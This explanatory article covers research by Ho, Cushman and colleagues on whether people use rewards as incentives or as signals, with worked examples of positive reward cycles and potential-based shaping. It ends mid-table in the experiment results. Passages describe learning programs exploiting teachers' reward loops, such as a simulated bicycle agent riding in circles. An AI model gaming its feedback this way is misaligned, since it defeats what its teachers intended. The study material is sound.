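# Do people teach with rewards as signals or as reinforcement? The experiments and how far they hold

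## Whether a teacher's reward is meant to motivate or to inform

Evaluative feedback is the reward or punishment that a teacher gives in response to what a learner does. Examples include praising or scolding a child, giving a dog a biscuit, and shocking a dog with an electric collar. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how animals and people learn from rewards. How people choose rewards when they teach is a separate question, and the answer depends on how they expect the learner to interpret the rewards.

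Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, start with two household examples. Two-year-old Alex uses the toilet for the first time, and his delighted parents give him a hug and some candy. A dog owner wants her dog, Fido, to walk to the house along a path and keep out of the flowerbeds, so she gives him a biscuit every time he moves along the path toward the house.

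Alex could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must have been right, since his parents gave him candy for it. Fido could likewise take his biscuit as a reward for the step or as a sign that the step was correct. Ho and colleagues turn this into two hypotheses about teachers. Under "evaluative feedback as reinforcement", people treat rewards and punishments as quantities and rely on the learner to collect as much reward as it can. Under "evaluative feedback as communication", people use them as signs and rely on the learner to work out what behavior the teacher has in mind.

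Four years earlier, Ho, Littman and colleagues had described this contrast in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* as two ways parents might reason when they give their four-year-old, Eve, stickers for using the toilet. They may expect her to use it again because she loves stickers. Or they may expect her to infer what she should be doing because she knows they don't give stickers without a reason.

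Both hypotheses are about the teacher, not the dog or child being taught. A dog might care only about biscuits while its owner rewards it as if it understood what she meant. The experiments test for this kind of mismatch.

The two uses of reward also overlap. A learner who understands that an action was correct still has to want to act correctly, and the 2015 paper includes that motive in what teachers expect. Ho and colleagues add that candy probably works as a sign of correctness because children like it. If the sign were arbitrary, parents could give candy for mistakes and scold for successes, which would seem unnatural. People may well mix the two uses in ordinary life, but an experiment can test which one governs their choices when the two call for different feedback.

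### Where the two hypotheses come from

The idea of reward as reinforcement goes back to the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who studied how animals learn to escape from puzzle boxes. In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), he formulated the law of effect. Under this law, when satisfaction accompanies or closely follows an animal's response to a situation, the response becomes more firmly connected with that situation and more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection. A teacher who wants a particular response can work backward from this law, getting the animal to do the thing and "rewarding him when he does, and punishing him when he does not".

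Thorndike would not have said that Alex thinks about candy, though. Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, stresses that in Thorndike's theory the satisfaction strengthens the bond between situation and response without becoming part of what the animal learns. Loosely speaking, the animal comes to feel like making that response in that situation, without expecting anything from it. In later theories, the learner can predict rewards and plan for them. The reinforcement hypothesis covers both the mechanical and the planning learner, because both end up doing what earns the most reward.

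Thorndike also thought that timing mattered a lot. He wrote that a shock is potent just as an animal starts down the wrong path, but that the same shock ten or twenty seconds later does little or nothing. This gives a trainer who thinks in terms of reinforcement a reason to reward each step of a long task instead of waiting for the end. B. F. Skinner, who told Thorndike in a 1939 letter that he had been "merely carrying on your puzzle box experiments", made this practice famous as shaping. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes shaping a pigeon to peck a button and then eat from a hopper. The trainer gives food when the bird moves toward the button, then when it touches the button, then when it pecks, and finally when it comes close enough to the hopper to feed itself.

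Shaping works, but it is harder than it sounds. The pigeon can't tell whether the food came because it stepped toward the button or because it flapped its wings three seconds earlier, and early researchers found their animals repeating movements that had nothing to do with the reward. A reward can also encourage the wrong behavior. If the pigeon gets food for moving toward the button, it can get more by backing away and approaching again. The trainer has to notice this and punish the retreat enough to cancel the gain.

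In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists applied conditioning to child-rearing. Ho and colleagues (2017) report that this approach had some later successes, such as in reinforcing altruistic behavior, but that it lost adherents as a general theory of social learning and the field turned to observation and instruction. Much work on parenting, cooperation in economic games and teaching among animals still assumes that social rewards act as incentives.

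The communication hypothesis draws on research into theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend. In a 1995 study by Andrew Meltzoff, 18-month-olds watched an adult try to do something and fail. The infants then performed the act the adult had intended, though they had never seen it completed. Research on pedagogy has added that children respond to signs that someone means to teach them, such as eye contact or hearing their own name. After such signs, children copy the demonstrator's action more faithfully and explore fewer alternatives.

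Ho and colleagues cite work by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others on how people interpret praise and criticism. People who believed that a teacher did not know their ability took praise as good news and criticism as bad. When they believed that the teacher did know their ability, the pattern reversed. This is hard to explain if praise is simply pleasant, like candy, because the taste of candy does not depend on what the giver knows. Research on motivation similarly distinguishes controlling rewards, which people see as attempts to shape their behavior, from informational rewards, which tell them that they are competent. Positive feedback lowered people's own interest in an activity when they saw it as controlling and raised it when they saw it as informational. The two categories correspond roughly to reinforcement and communication.

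Even Thorndike's later experiments can be interpreted in terms of information. He gave people long lists of words, had them answer each with a number or another word, and announced "right" or "wrong". People tended to repeat answers that had earned a "right", but a "wrong" did not seem to make them drop an answer. Thorndike took this as evidence that punishment is much weaker than reward. Hearst points out that the two words give different amounts of information. If the answer is a number from 1 to 10, someone who hears "right" knows the answer, while someone who hears "wrong" still has nine possibilities left.

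Most of this work shows that learners can treat feedback or a demonstration as a message, but not that teachers rely on their doing so. Ho and colleagues (2017) argue for communication on normative grounds, because a learner that treats feedback as information about what is worth doing can keep up the behavior after the teacher has gone. What teachers actually do is an empirical question, and testing it requires a more precise description of the learner.

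### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how a learner can find out from experience which behavior brings the most reward over time. Its basic terms apply to Fido's yard if we divide the yard into square tiles. A *state* is the learner's situation, here the tile Fido stands on. An *action* is something he can do there, such as walking one tile up, down, left or right.

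A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "Follow the path toward the house, and if you are in the flowerbed, step back onto the path." It covers even the tiles that a well-trained Fido would never enter, and a teacher has to decide what to do about those tiles too. The *target policy* is the one the owner wants Fido to learn. She can't give it to him directly, so she watches him take a step and responds with feedback, which Ho and colleagues represent as a number from −1 to +1. Moderate praise might be +0.5 and an electric shock −1.

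Reward is what the learner receives now, while the *value* of an action is the total reward the learner can expect from that action onward, provided that it acts well afterward. Opening a jar of honey has value because it leads to eating the honey, even though the opening itself gives no pleasure. Likewise, Fido's first step onto the path may have high value even if his owner gives him nothing for it, as long as it leads to tiles where he gets biscuits.

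The *discount rate*, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a learner values later reward relative to immediate reward. With γ = 0.9, a biscuit now counts as 1, a biscuit one step later as 0.9, two steps later as 0.81, and ten steps later as about 0.35. With γ = 0.5, the biscuit ten steps away counts as about a thousandth of a biscuit. Roughly, a learner looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is about ten steps at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. A *higher* discount rate here means a more patient learner, so the name is a little confusing. A learner with γ at or near 0 is *myopic*, meaning it looks only at the immediate reward.

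A *model-free* learner keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state and adjusts it after every move. A model-free Fido has no map of the yard, but he has learned by trial and error that going up from a particular tile tends to turn out well. This is close to operant conditioning, Skinner's account of how consequences shape behavior. A *model-based* learner knows, or learns, where each action leads and what reward it brings, and uses that knowledge to plan. If Fido's owner starts giving biscuits at the far end of the path, a model-based Fido can plan a route there from anywhere in the yard after receiving one. A model-free Fido generally has to walk around more before the biscuits affect his choices on distant tiles.

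The model-free Fido and the model-based Fido are both *reward-maximizing learners*. They differ only in how they go about getting biscuits, so the distinction between them is separate from the one between reinforcement and communication. An *action-signaling learner* treats feedback as evidence about which action the target policy prescribes. It does not add up biscuits, so the discount rate does not affect how it interprets them.

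### Why one action is not enough

Suppose a teacher wants a learner to press the left of two levers, once, so she rewards a left press and punishes a right press. A reward-maximizing learner presses left to get the reward, while an action-signaling learner does so because it takes the feedback to mean that left is correct. Because nothing follows the press, an action's value is just its immediate reward, so the most valuable action is always the one the teacher marked as correct. The teacher therefore has no reason to give the two learners different feedback, and an observer cannot tell from her feedback which one she had in mind.

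It is hard to tell from a single visit to the toilet whether Alex's candy is meant to motivate him or to inform him. Thorndike's word lists have the same problem, because a person who enjoys hearing "right" and a person who wants to know the correct answer will both repeat the answer that earned it. Ho and colleagues note that most studies of reward learning use "bandit" tasks, in which people choose among slot machines with different payoffs. These tasks have a single state and the same problem, however many times people play. Experiments on repeated games usually involve single actions too, and researchers commonly treat the payoffs only as incentives.

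Fido's walk is different because one step changes what he can do next. He might start on the path one tile short of the door, with a biscuit for every step toward the house and nothing for a step away. If he goes in, he gets one biscuit and the lesson ends. If he first backs up a tile, he gets nothing for that step, but he can then earn one biscuit for coming forward again and another for going in. An action-signaling Fido goes into the house, but a reward-maximizing Fido with enough patience may never go in, because he can keep earning biscuits by walking back and forth on the path. Computer scientists call this a positive reward cycle.

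The owner could prevent this by saving her biscuits until Fido enters the house, or by punishing the backward steps heavily enough to make the detour a loss. She should do something like this if she thinks of him as a reward maximizer. If she thinks of her biscuits as messages, she doesn't need to, and can sensibly use them to say "yes, that way" at every correct step. Her feedback over the whole yard can therefore help show what sort of learner she has in mind, which her feedback for a single lever press could not.

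This requires a task with several steps and a way back to earlier states, and a learner that cares about later rewards. Ho and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that a myopic learner, which cares only about the immediate reward, would behave just like an action-signaling learner. So an owner who rewards every correct step may be using rewards as signals, or she may assume that dogs don't think ahead.

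### Machines that learn from people's feedback

Engineers also let people train software by rewarding and punishing it. The obvious method is to take a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, such as one that can learn a video game from its score, and replace the score with human feedback. Ho and colleagues (2017) report that this has worked poorly. People create reward cycles, which the algorithm exploits. They also tend to stop giving rewards once the machine has learned the task, and a system designed to maximize reward then gradually unlearns it.

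The same learning algorithms do well when a computer program acts as the teacher and assigns rewards across the whole environment in a way that avoids cycles. The problem arises when they treat a person's feedback as something to maximize, although the person meant it as a comment on the action. A system that does this may learn something its teacher never wanted, and the better it is at maximizing, the more thoroughly it learns it. Knowing the theory does not seem to help teachers much, since Ho and colleagues describe reward cycles as a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning.

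Engineers can make the learner myopic, which stops it from planning its way around a cycle but also prevents useful generalization to future actions. They can also build it to interpret feedback as signals about the correct action. Two research groups did this in 2013 and 2014, and people found the resulting machines easier to teach. The experiments with Fido and Alex bear on whether that advantage reflects a general human habit, but only indirectly for machines, because participants taught virtual dogs and virtual children, and the researchers never presented a learner as a robot or an artificial intelligence.

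## How two kinds of learner respond to the same feedback

To find out which learner a teacher has in mind, Ho and colleagues needed a task in which the same feedback would send the two learners in different directions. They turned Fido's yard into a grid of nine tiles and called the exercise the path-following task. The dog starts at the bottom left, and the house is at the top right. The four tiles at the bottom right are garden, and the remaining tiles form a path up the left side and across the top. The letters in this plan are only for reference:

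| C (path) | D (path) | House |
|---|---|---|
| B (path) | Garden (middle) | Garden |
| A (start) | Garden | Garden |

Fido can walk one tile up, down, left or right, as long as he stays on the grid. The teacher wants him to go up, up, right and right, which takes him from A through B, C and D into the house. The first three steps are *intermediate actions*, correct steps that do not yet complete the task. The fourth ends the lesson, so Fido can't earn any more biscuits that day. The route through the garden, right along the bottom and then up the right-hand side, also takes four steps.

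In 2015, Ho and colleagues chose dogs as the learners because most people know dogs but don't credit them with very sophisticated thinking. They expected people to think of children as more sophisticated and to be less familiar with robots. The task is therefore a fairly demanding test of the communication hypothesis, since people might not expect a dog to understand a message about somebody's intentions.

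A learning strategy is a rule that turns the whole history of the learner's steps and the teacher's feedback into a policy. Ho and colleagues wrote down two such rules, one for each kind of learner. Each rule is used to calculate what that learner would end up doing, given the feedback a person has provided. Ho and colleagues stress that neither rule is a model of the people who took part. The rules don't predict what feedback a person will give, such as how harshly they will scold a dog for stepping on the flowers.

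### The reward-maximizing learner

The reward-maximizing learner treats feedback as something to collect. It assigns each action *a* in each state *s* a value, written Q:

Q(s, a) = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + γ³f₃ + …

Here f₀ is the feedback for the action itself, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback for the steps that follow, assuming the learner picks those steps to make the total as large as possible. The discount rate γ shrinks each later payment. (If the outcomes are uncertain, the learner uses the expected total.) In every state, the learner then takes the action with the highest value:

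π(s) = the action a for which Q(s, a) is largest

The equations hold for both model-based and model-free learners. The actions a reward maximizer eventually prefers depend only on the feedback, the layout of the yard and γ, so Ho and colleagues could analyze their first experiments without choosing a learning algorithm.

### The action-signaling learner

The action-signaling learner assumes that the teacher has a target policy in mind and tries to work out which one. A policy assigns one action to every tile except the house, where the lesson ends. On this grid, three of those tiles allow two actions, four allow three, and the middle tile allows four, which gives 2³ × 3⁴ × 4 = 2,592 possible policies. In the simplest version of the model, the learner begins by treating them all as equally likely.

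It then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The learner multiplies the probability of each candidate policy by how likely the teacher's feedback would be if that candidate were the real target. If we write π⋆ for the target policy, the rule is:

P(π⋆ | history) ∝ P(π⋆) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, π⋆) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π⋆) × …

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the learner rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To use the rule, it needs some idea of how teachers behave. Ho and colleagues give it an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, on which positive feedback is more likely after a correct action and negative feedback is more likely after an incorrect one:

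P(f | the action was correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kf))

P(f | the action was incorrect) = 1 / (1 + e^(kf))

The number k is the slope. A teacher with a large k almost never praises a mistake, while one with a small k is more erratic. Ho and colleagues set it to 2 in the experiments where people trained live algorithms. They report that the exact shape of the curve made little difference in simulations and pilot studies, where a curve built from straight segments gave similar results.

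Suppose Fido is on tile B, where he can go up, down or right, and he has no idea which is correct. Each action has a probability of 0.33. He goes up and his owner praises him, which counts as +0.5. With a slope of 2, the formula gives this praise a likelihood of 0.73 if going up is correct and 0.27 if it isn't. The updated probability that up is correct is

(0.33 × 0.73) / (0.33 × 0.73 + 0.67 × 0.27) ≈ 0.58.

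If he goes up from B on another day and his owner praises him again, the probability rises to about 0.79, and a third praise raises it to about 0.91. Each praise multiplies the odds that the action is correct by about 2.7. A biscuit, worth +1, multiplies them by about 7.4, the same as two praises.

Scolding is less informative than praise on tile B. If Fido steps right from B into the garden and gets −0.5, the probability that right is correct falls from 0.33 to about 0.16, but up and down are still tied at 0.42 each. Hearst saw the same asymmetry in Thorndike's word lists. On tile A, where only two actions are possible, Fido learns exactly as much from a scold for going right as from praise for going up.

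When the teacher does nothing, f is 0 and both formulas give one half. The feedback then fits a correct action and an incorrect one equally well, so the learner's probabilities don't change. A teacher who silently watches Fido take three correct steps may feel that her silence means approval, but this learner doesn't count it as evidence that the steps were correct.

For each possible action on the current tile, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the policies that prescribe it, then takes the action with the largest total. Repeated praise makes the learner surer of an action, so it does keep a kind of tally. But if it starts with all policies equally likely, it keeps a separate tally for each tile, so a biscuit on tile C doesn't make the learner more likely to step onto B to reach C.

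In the simpler 2015 model, the learner treated feedback as a direct score of an action's correctness and took the highest-scoring action on each tile. The Bayesian version adds degrees of confidence and lets a researcher change the learner's initial expectations about what a teacher might want.

### Feedback that pays for going in circles

A teacher who gives feedback on every step might give Fido +0.5 for each correct step along the path and for each step out of the garden, −0.5 for each wrong step, and +1 for entering the house. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the experiments.

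An action-signaling Fido learns the task from this feedback. He learns to go up at A and B, and right at C and D. The middle garden tile has two exits onto the path, left and up, and both earn praise, so the feedback gives him no reason to prefer one. This does no harm, because a dog who has learned the task never stands there.

When a reward-maximizing Fido reaches D, he can enter the house, which gives him +1 and ends the lesson. He can instead step down into the garden for −0.5, left to B for +0.5, up to C for +0.5, and right to D for +0.5. These four steps also total +1, but they bring him back to D, where he can still enter the house or repeat the loop.

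Discounting makes the loop less attractive, but not by enough. With γ = 0.9, one round is worth

−0.5 + (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.81 × 0.5) + (0.729 × 0.5) ≈ 0.72.

Each further round starts four steps later, so it is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, times as much as the round before. All the rounds together are worth 0.72 / (1 − 0.9⁴), or about 2.09. Turning back from D to C is worth about 1.64 if Fido then returns to D and starts looping. Going into the house is worth only 1, so it is the worst of the three things he can do on D, although it is the only one for which his owner gives him a biscuit.

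This is a positive reward cycle. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analyzed the problem in 1999. A year earlier, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had run into it when they rewarded a program for making progress toward a goal on a simulated bicycle, and the program learned to ride in loops. In the basic definition that Ho and colleagues take from Ng, Harada and Russell, a positive reward cycle is a sequence of actions that brings the learner back to the state where it started, with a discounted total of feedback above zero:

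F(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + γⁿF(sₙ, aₙ, s₀) > 0

A loop can earn positive total feedback from the teacher and still be worth less than finishing the task, so a positive total is not quite enough to predict that the teacher will fail. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, Fido's loop is worth about 0.48 for one round and 0.81 if he repeats it forever. Reaching the house is worth 1, so he goes inside.

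In an appendix, Ho and colleagues give a stricter definition that handles this case. The learner's route must return to its starting state, include at least one action that differs from the target policy, and earn a larger discounted total reward than following the target policy from the same state. The total includes any rewards from sources other than the teacher and counts rewards only as far ahead as the learner plans. Under this definition, the loop from D is a positive reward cycle at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.8.

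They then prove that a teacher's fixed pattern of feedback cannot teach the target policy to a reward-maximizing learner if the pattern contains a positive reward cycle. Given enough experience, a reward-maximizing algorithm settles on the policy with the highest value from every state. If there is a positive reward cycle, the target policy does not have the highest value in at least one state, so the algorithm must settle on a different policy.

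The theorem describes the behavior that learning eventually produces, so a learner that is slow or explores little could still do the task for a while before it discovers the loop. Removing rewarding loops is also necessary but not sufficient for teaching a reward maximizer with fixed feedback. Suppose the owner gives a biscuit at the house and nothing anywhere else. No loop earns a net reward, but Fido can reach the house just as quickly by walking through the flowers, so he has no reason to prefer the path.

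The argument assumes fixed feedback, but a real teacher can watch Fido circling through her garden and change her mind about the praise. Ho and colleagues say that the argument extends to changing feedback in much the same way, and they draw on a teacher's ability to revise her praise when reasoning about what she intends. One cycle in her feedback might be an oversight, since it takes some thought to notice that a series of sensible comments adds up to a loop the dog gains by repeating. But a teacher who means to set incentives should fix the cycle once the dog starts exploiting it, so if she keeps praising the same steps, it becomes harder to believe that she is thinking about incentives. Most people's feedback did contain cycles of this kind.

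### What the loop is worth to different learners

Whether a set of rewards contains a cycle depends on the learner as well as the rewards. In Fido's case, it depends on his discount rate, γ. The loop begins with a punishment and brings rewards over the next three steps, so he has to value those later rewards enough to accept the punishment. Setting the value of endless looping equal to 1 and solving for γ gives a threshold of about 0.83. Fido circles through the garden if his γ is above that threshold and goes into the house if it is below. By the rough rule that a learner looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, 0.83 corresponds to about six steps, which is longer than the loop.

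A myopic Fido, with γ at 0, never enters the loop, because the correct step pays most on every path tile.

Loops can also tempt a learner who has limited time. Suppose Fido knows that a lesson lasts eight steps and doesn't discount future rewards. Going straight to the house earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 and leaves four steps unused. Going around the loop once first uses all eight steps and earns 3.5. With twelve steps, he can go around twice and earn 4.5. With only six, no detour beats going straight to the house, at least with this teacher. A teacher who gives nothing for a backward step, instead of scolding, creates a shorter loop on the path itself, which Fido can gain from with only two steps to spare.

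An observer can therefore tell a dog that likes to finish its work from one that likes biscuits only if there is enough time for their behavior to differ. Engineers who write reward functions by hand or have a language model write them worry about the same arithmetic. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses for each step can favor longer routes or delayed endings in tasks that have a time limit or a final state.

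Fido may also have preferences of his own, such as avoiding unnecessary walking or playing in the flowerbed. These can matter a good deal, although Ho and colleagues, who mention both, assume that such rewards are negligible. If each step carries an effort penalty of 0.25 and Fido doesn't discount, the effort of the loop's four steps exactly cancels its net reward of 1, and with any larger penalty he goes home. If the flowers are worth +0.5 to him, they fully offset the scolding for entering the garden. If he values a warm bed in the house at more than about 1.1, he will go inside even at γ = 0.9, because the bed and the owner's +1 together exceed the 2.09 he could get from looping.

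This affects what an observer can conclude about a teacher. Whether her feedback contains a cycle depends on the learner's patience, time limit and desires. If she imagines a dog that is eager to get indoors, she can praise every step as an incentive and expect no cycle. Ho and colleagues gave participants no indication that the learner had any motivation of its own, and the algorithms that people trained had none, but participants may have assumed that the learner had some.

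Giving feedback may also take effort, or a teacher may lose interest after many steps with little progress. Ho and colleagues leave these factors out of their model and say that future work needs to examine them. In their framework, effort and boredom would affect the feedback itself, so a teacher who stops giving biscuits because she is bored could look like one who is deliberately removing an incentive.

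### How a teacher could remove the loop

A teacher who wants to work with incentives can avoid rewarding loops in several ways. The simplest is to give positive rewards only at the end. She gives +1 when Fido enters the house, scolds him whenever he steps into the garden, and otherwise does nothing. Fido then gains nothing by going in loops. As long as γ is below 1, delay also reduces the value of the final reward, so a reward maximizer takes the path and goes in.

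This solution creates a problem for the action-signaling learner. On tile B, going right leads to the garden and earns a scolding, but going up and going down both earn zero, so Fido can't tell whether to walk toward the house or back to where he started. Feedback that gives a reward maximizer a good incentive can therefore leave out information that an action-signaling learner needs. Ho and colleagues use nearly the same case to show that the two learners need different feedback.

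Ho and colleagues point out that the teacher can always remove a positive reward cycle by making the intermediate rewards smaller, without dropping them entirely. In the example, where the house earns +1 and each wrong step earns −0.5, the loop from D stops being worthwhile at γ = 0.9 once praise for the other steps falls below about 0.35. If Fido doesn't discount at all, she has to cut it to about 0.17, because three praises must then add up to no more than one scolding. Ho and colleagues therefore treat the size of intermediate rewards as a key sign of whether people are using feedback as incentives.

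She could also raise the penalty for stepping into the garden from −0.5 to −1, which on the experiments' scale means a mild shock instead of a scolding, and leave everything else the same. The table compares the discounted value of looping forever from D under the two penalties. Going into the house is worth 1 in every row.

| Discount rate γ | Looping, garden penalty −0.5 | Looping, garden penalty −1 |
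|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.07 | −0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | −0.04 |
| 0.9 | 2.09 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 11.9 |

At γ = 0.9 the harsher penalty works, since looping is now worth 0.64 and the house is worth 1. At γ = 0.99 it fails badly, because each round still brings three praises worth 1.5 in total against a shock of 1, and a very patient dog takes many future rounds into account. The threshold is now about γ = 0.92. To deter a learner that doesn't discount, the shock would have to be at least as large as the three praises combined. That is more than the scale allows, so the teacher would also have to reduce the praise.

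So whether a punishment is large enough depends on how patient the teacher thinks the dog is, and she may not know. She could try rewarding each correct step only once, on the first day Fido takes it, so that he can't keep earning biscuits for the same step. This isn't completely safe either, because *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which route a learner prefers.

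### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to reward progress that is safe whatever the learner's discount rate. The method is called potential-based shaping. The teacher first gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), its potential, which says roughly how good a place it is to be. She then pays the learner for changes in potential, on top of whatever rewards the task already has:

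F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the tile the learner leaves and s′ is the tile it enters. *Potential* is a term from physics, and can be pictured as height on a hill. Walking uphill earns points and walking downhill loses them, so anyone who returns to the same spot has gained nothing. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) turns this analogy into mathematics by treating the shaping rewards as the gradient, or slope, of the potential.

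In Fido's yard, the owner could set each tile's potential to −0.5 times its number of steps from the house. The house then has a potential of 0, D has −0.5, C has −1, B has −1.5 and A has −2. The middle garden tile is two steps from the house, by way of D, so it has −1. Without discounting, Fido receives +0.5 for each step closer to the house and −0.5 for each step farther away.

Now Fido tries the loop from D again under the shaping rule. He loses 0.5 points for going down into the garden, as before, and another 0.5 for going left onto B, because he is now three steps from the house instead of two. He earns 0.5 for going up to C and 0.5 for going right to D, so the total is zero. The owner who comments on every step gave the same feedback except on the step from the garden to B, which she praised because Fido was getting off her flowers. The shaping rule deducts points for that step because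 he will later earn points for covering the same ground again. This lowers the loop's total by 1, which removes all of its gain.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop must sum to zero. With discounting, the total can differ from zero. At γ = 0.9, the four shaping rewards on Fido's loop are −0.40, −0.35, +0.60 and +0.55, and their discounted total is about +0.17. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common claim that shaping rewards sum to zero around a cycle, and explains that the relevant total covers everything the learner does from then on.

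For Fido on D, that total is always 0.5. If he goes straight into the house, the shaping rule gives him 0.9 × 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. If he loops once first, he gets 0.17 for the loop and 0.5 for the house, but the 0.5 comes four steps later and is discounted to 0.33, so the total is 0.17 + 0.33 = 0.5. If he loops forever, the discounted rewards also add up to 0.5. Since no route increases his shaping reward, he has to choose based on the other rewards, such as the biscuit in the house.

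The reason is that almost everything in the sum cancels. Each time Fido enters a tile he gains its potential, and when he leaves it on the next step he pays the same amount back. The γ in the formula makes the two entries match after discounting. As *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows in a two-line proof, the discounted payments over T steps come to

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state).

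If the episode ends in the house, the potential there is 0 and only −Φ(starting state) remains. Fido can't change this constant, since he is already on the starting tile. The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states. Otherwise the leftover potential would make ending the lesson look better or worse than it is.

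Shaping of this kind doesn't change which policy is best, so it can't keep Fido out of the garden. A walk to the house through the flowers starts and ends at the same potentials as a walk along the path, so it brings the same shaping total. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives a starker example, a navigation task with lava. The learner receives the same discounted shaping total whether it dies or reaches the goal, so only the task's own reward separates the two outcomes. Fido's owner still needs an ordinary scolding for the garden and an ordinary biscuit for the house. The shaping rewards can help Fido find the house sooner, though how much they help depends on the potential she picks.

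Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that only potential-based additions to the rewards for steps are guaranteed to preserve the best policies without any assumptions about the environment or its original rewards. Other schemes can work, but they depend on facts about the particular yard and dog. The shock worked for a dog with γ = 0.9 but failed for a more patient one.

A teacher's ordinary comments are hard to convert into this safe form because potentials belong to states, whereas "good dog" is about what the dog has just done. Researchers have tried letting the potential depend on the action as well as the state. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), the guarantee then holds only if the learner adds the potential back in when it chooses an action. In effect, Fido would have to do more than collect rewards, because he would need to know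 which part was advice and correct for it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for turning any reward function into a potential-based one, with potentials that depend on the state, the action and the time, and reports that later work found it could change the best policy. Potentials that change over time but depend only on the state do keep the guarantee, so a teacher who uses them can revise them as the lessons go on.

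Few dog owners would work out a table of potentials, but Ho and colleagues found with simulated teachers that much cruder incentives were enough. For each of six learning algorithms, they ran 1,000 simulated teachers with one of two fixed styles of feedback. An incentive-minded teacher gave moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backward on the path, and a large reward for entering the house from the path. A signaling teacher gave moderate rewards for moving along the path and for leaving the garden, a large reward for entering the house from the path, and moderate punishments for everything else.

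The incentive-minded style eventually taught every algorithm the task, including the action-signaling ones. Zero feedback teaches an action-signaling learner nothing, but this teacher also punished backward steps, so the learner could find the path by elimination. On tile B, for example, she scolded the dog for going down as well as for going right, which left only up. The signaling style worked mainly for the action-signaling learners. One reward maximizer, a model-free learner that started out expecting no reward, did noticeably better with it than the other reward maximizers because it stuck to rewards it already knew and explored less of the yard. A person who wanted to train a reward maximizer on this grid could therefore have done so within the limits of the experiment, with a large reward at the house and a few well-placed scoldings.

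## What people reward and punish in single actions

In Experiment 1a, Ho and colleagues tested whether people give feedback suited to a reward maximizer when nobody tells them how the dog learns. They recruited 40 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and paid them a dollar each. They excluded one person because of a technical error, leaving 39.

Participants read that they would help train a school of 24 dogs to walk into the house on their own, following the path and staying out of the garden. Each dog had its own color and took one step. The grid allows 24 different steps, including the two that lead back out of the house, so each participant saw every step once. For each dog, participants imagined that they had just placed it on its tile. They then watched it turn and walk onto the next tile, and set a slider to show how they would respond.

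The slider ran from −1 to +1 and had five evenly spaced marks: a mild but uncomfortable shock, a scolding ("Bad dog"), doing nothing, praise ("Good dog!") and a few delicious treats. It started at "doing nothing", and people could leave it anywhere between the marks. Ho and colleagues told them that the scale was balanced, so that a shock was as bad as the treats were good. To keep two dogs in a row from looking like one dog on a walk, they also shuffled the steps so that no dog started on the tile where the previous one had stopped.

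Ho and colleagues had a rating for every step, so they could add up the rewards and punishments a participant would have given a dog for walking any route through the yard.

### The loops in people's feedback

The researchers had chosen one route in advance: up, up, right, down, down and left. It takes the dog from the start to the tile beside the house and then back through the garden. A teacher who rewards every correct step and punishes every incorrect one would reward four of these steps, including the last, which gets the dog out of the flowers, and punish two. With nothing stronger than praise and scolding, the dog would earn a net reward of +1. The participants' ratings for the route added up to +1.20 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.61. This total is positive because the route has only two wrong steps, not because people were generous overall, since the average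 of all their ratings was −0.03.

Even when a route gives a positive total reward, a reward-maximizing dog might do better by going home. Ho and colleagues computed the best policy for a reward-maximizing learner under each person's ratings, had a simulated dog follow it, and checked whether the dog returned to a tile it had already visited. With a discount rate of γ = 0.99, it did so for 38 of the 39 participants. They report that the result held at several other discount rates.

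That count is less decisive than it sounds, because someone who moved the slider at random would almost always create a loop too. Outside the house, the yard has ten pairs of neighboring tiles that a dog can walk back and forth between. With random ratings, each of these walks has an even chance of a total reward above zero, so the chance that none of them does is about one in a thousand. The 38 loops show that people did not build the careful schedule a patient reward maximizer needs. This counts against the reinforcement hypothesis, but we can infer little from it about what people were doing instead. The route that Ho and colleagues chose in advance is better evidence on that point, because random ratings would have averaged zero on it.

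### What people thought a dog would like

Both calculations assume that the slider numbers match how much the feedback pleases or hurts a dog. If a participant thought a scolding hurts a dog far more than praise pleases it, her ratings could add up to +1 on a route she would expect any dog to avoid. So after the training, Ho and colleagues described eight short sequences of feedback and asked participants whether a dog would prefer each one to nothing. The table gives the number of people, out of 39, who thought it would. In the table, a biscuit means the top of the slider.

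| Reward that follows | After two scoldings | After one shock |
|---|---|---|
| Two praises | 25 | 16 |
| One biscuit | 25 | 16 |
| Three praises | 32 | 22 |
| Four praises | 35 | not asked |
| Two biscuits | not asked | 27 |

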